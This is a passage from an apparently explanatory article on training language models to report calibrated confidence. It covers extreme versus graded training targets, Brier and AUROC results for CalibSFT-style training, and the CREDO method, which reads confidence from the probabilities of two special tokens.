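A report near 0 or 100 is warranted if nearly all the answers that look alike to the model are wrong or nearly all are right. Even if the model always succeeds or always fails on each question across repeated tests, it must also be able to tell which kind of question it is facing. Most of Gemma's training questions were of one kind or the other, but on new questions it put more than a fifth of its answers in the wrong group.

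A perfect record in a small sample also doesn't prove that a model will always answer a question correctly. A model with a 95% chance of answering correctly will get ten out of ten right about 60% of the time, and 50 out of 50 about 8% of the time. Cacioli's end targets of 5 and 95, instead of 0 and 100, allow for some of this doubt.

The penalty for exaggerating confidence grows with the gap between the report and the true chance of being correct. Reporting 100 when the true chance is 98% adds only 0.0004 to the average Brier score, while reporting 100 when it is 77% adds 0.053.

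Two further experiments by Wang and colleagues show that extreme targets can help or hurt. In the first, they trained on the original, unbalanced mixture of targets, and about 76% of the model's reports were at the extremes, compared with 14% when they balanced the targets. Yet the unbalanced mixture gave a slightly higher AUROC (0.817 against 0.799) and a slightly lower Brier score (0.166 against 0.173). Many of the training questions were ones the model always got right or always got wrong, so extreme targets suited them.

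The second experiment used only questions that the model had answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. Training with targets of only 0 and 1 gave an AUROC of 0.681 and a Brier score of 0.325 on maths tests. Mixing each question's success rate into the targets, as CalibSFT does, improved these to 0.797 and 0.177. The 0 and 1 targets had labelled every answer as certainly right or certainly wrong, although the model's results on these questions were mixed.

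### Reading confidence as a continuous quantity

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, published in September 2026, avoids printed numbers altogether. Its method, CREDO, adds two special markers to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The prompt tells the model to end with the high marker if its answer is more likely right than wrong, and otherwise with the low one. The reply that a user sees is therefore a binary report. The confidence figure comes from the probabilities of the two markers before the model chooses one:

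confidence = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

This ratio can take any value between 0 and 1. Training can also adjust it more directly than a printed number. With a printed number, the reward measures how well the sampled number scored, but not how the score would change if the number were slightly different. The ratio changes smoothly with the model's internal settings, so the training software can calculate which way to adjust them and by how much, without waiting for the model to produce a rare value.

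*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* trained Qwen3-8B with this method three times on maths and three times on coding, and compared the method with others in which the model prints a number.

| Method | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, coding | AUROC, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.199 | 0.775 | 0.182 | 0.753 |
| RLCR | 0.159 | 0.831 | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| DCPO | 0.217 | 0.848 | 0.153 | 0.776 |
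| CREDO | 0.103 | 0.933 | 0.064 | 0.850 |

CREDO also allowed 372 possible cutoffs on maths and 932 on coding, compared with 10 to 22 for the other trained models. It was clearly better at separating correct from incorrect answers on maths, but its advantage on coding disappears if DCPO's confidence also comes from token probabilities, since the digit-weighted version of DCPO had an AUROC of 0.849.

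In one version, the researchers trained the ratio only on whether each answer was right, so every target was 0 or 1, but the ratio still gave graded confidence. On maths, it had a calibration error of 0.101 and an AUROC of 0.924. The squared error is smallest at the average of the targets, so if 70% of similar answers are right, the best value for the ratio is 0.7. A model can't report that average in printed text unless it learns to write "0.7".

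In another version, the target was only the share of the eight answers to a question that were right, so right and wrong answers to the same question had the same target. The AUROC on maths was 0.918, nearly as high. Most of the trained signal's ability to find mistakes could therefore have come from differences in how often the model gets each question right, with little coming from differences between answers to the same question. Each of these two versions was trained only once, so the small difference between them may be due to chance.
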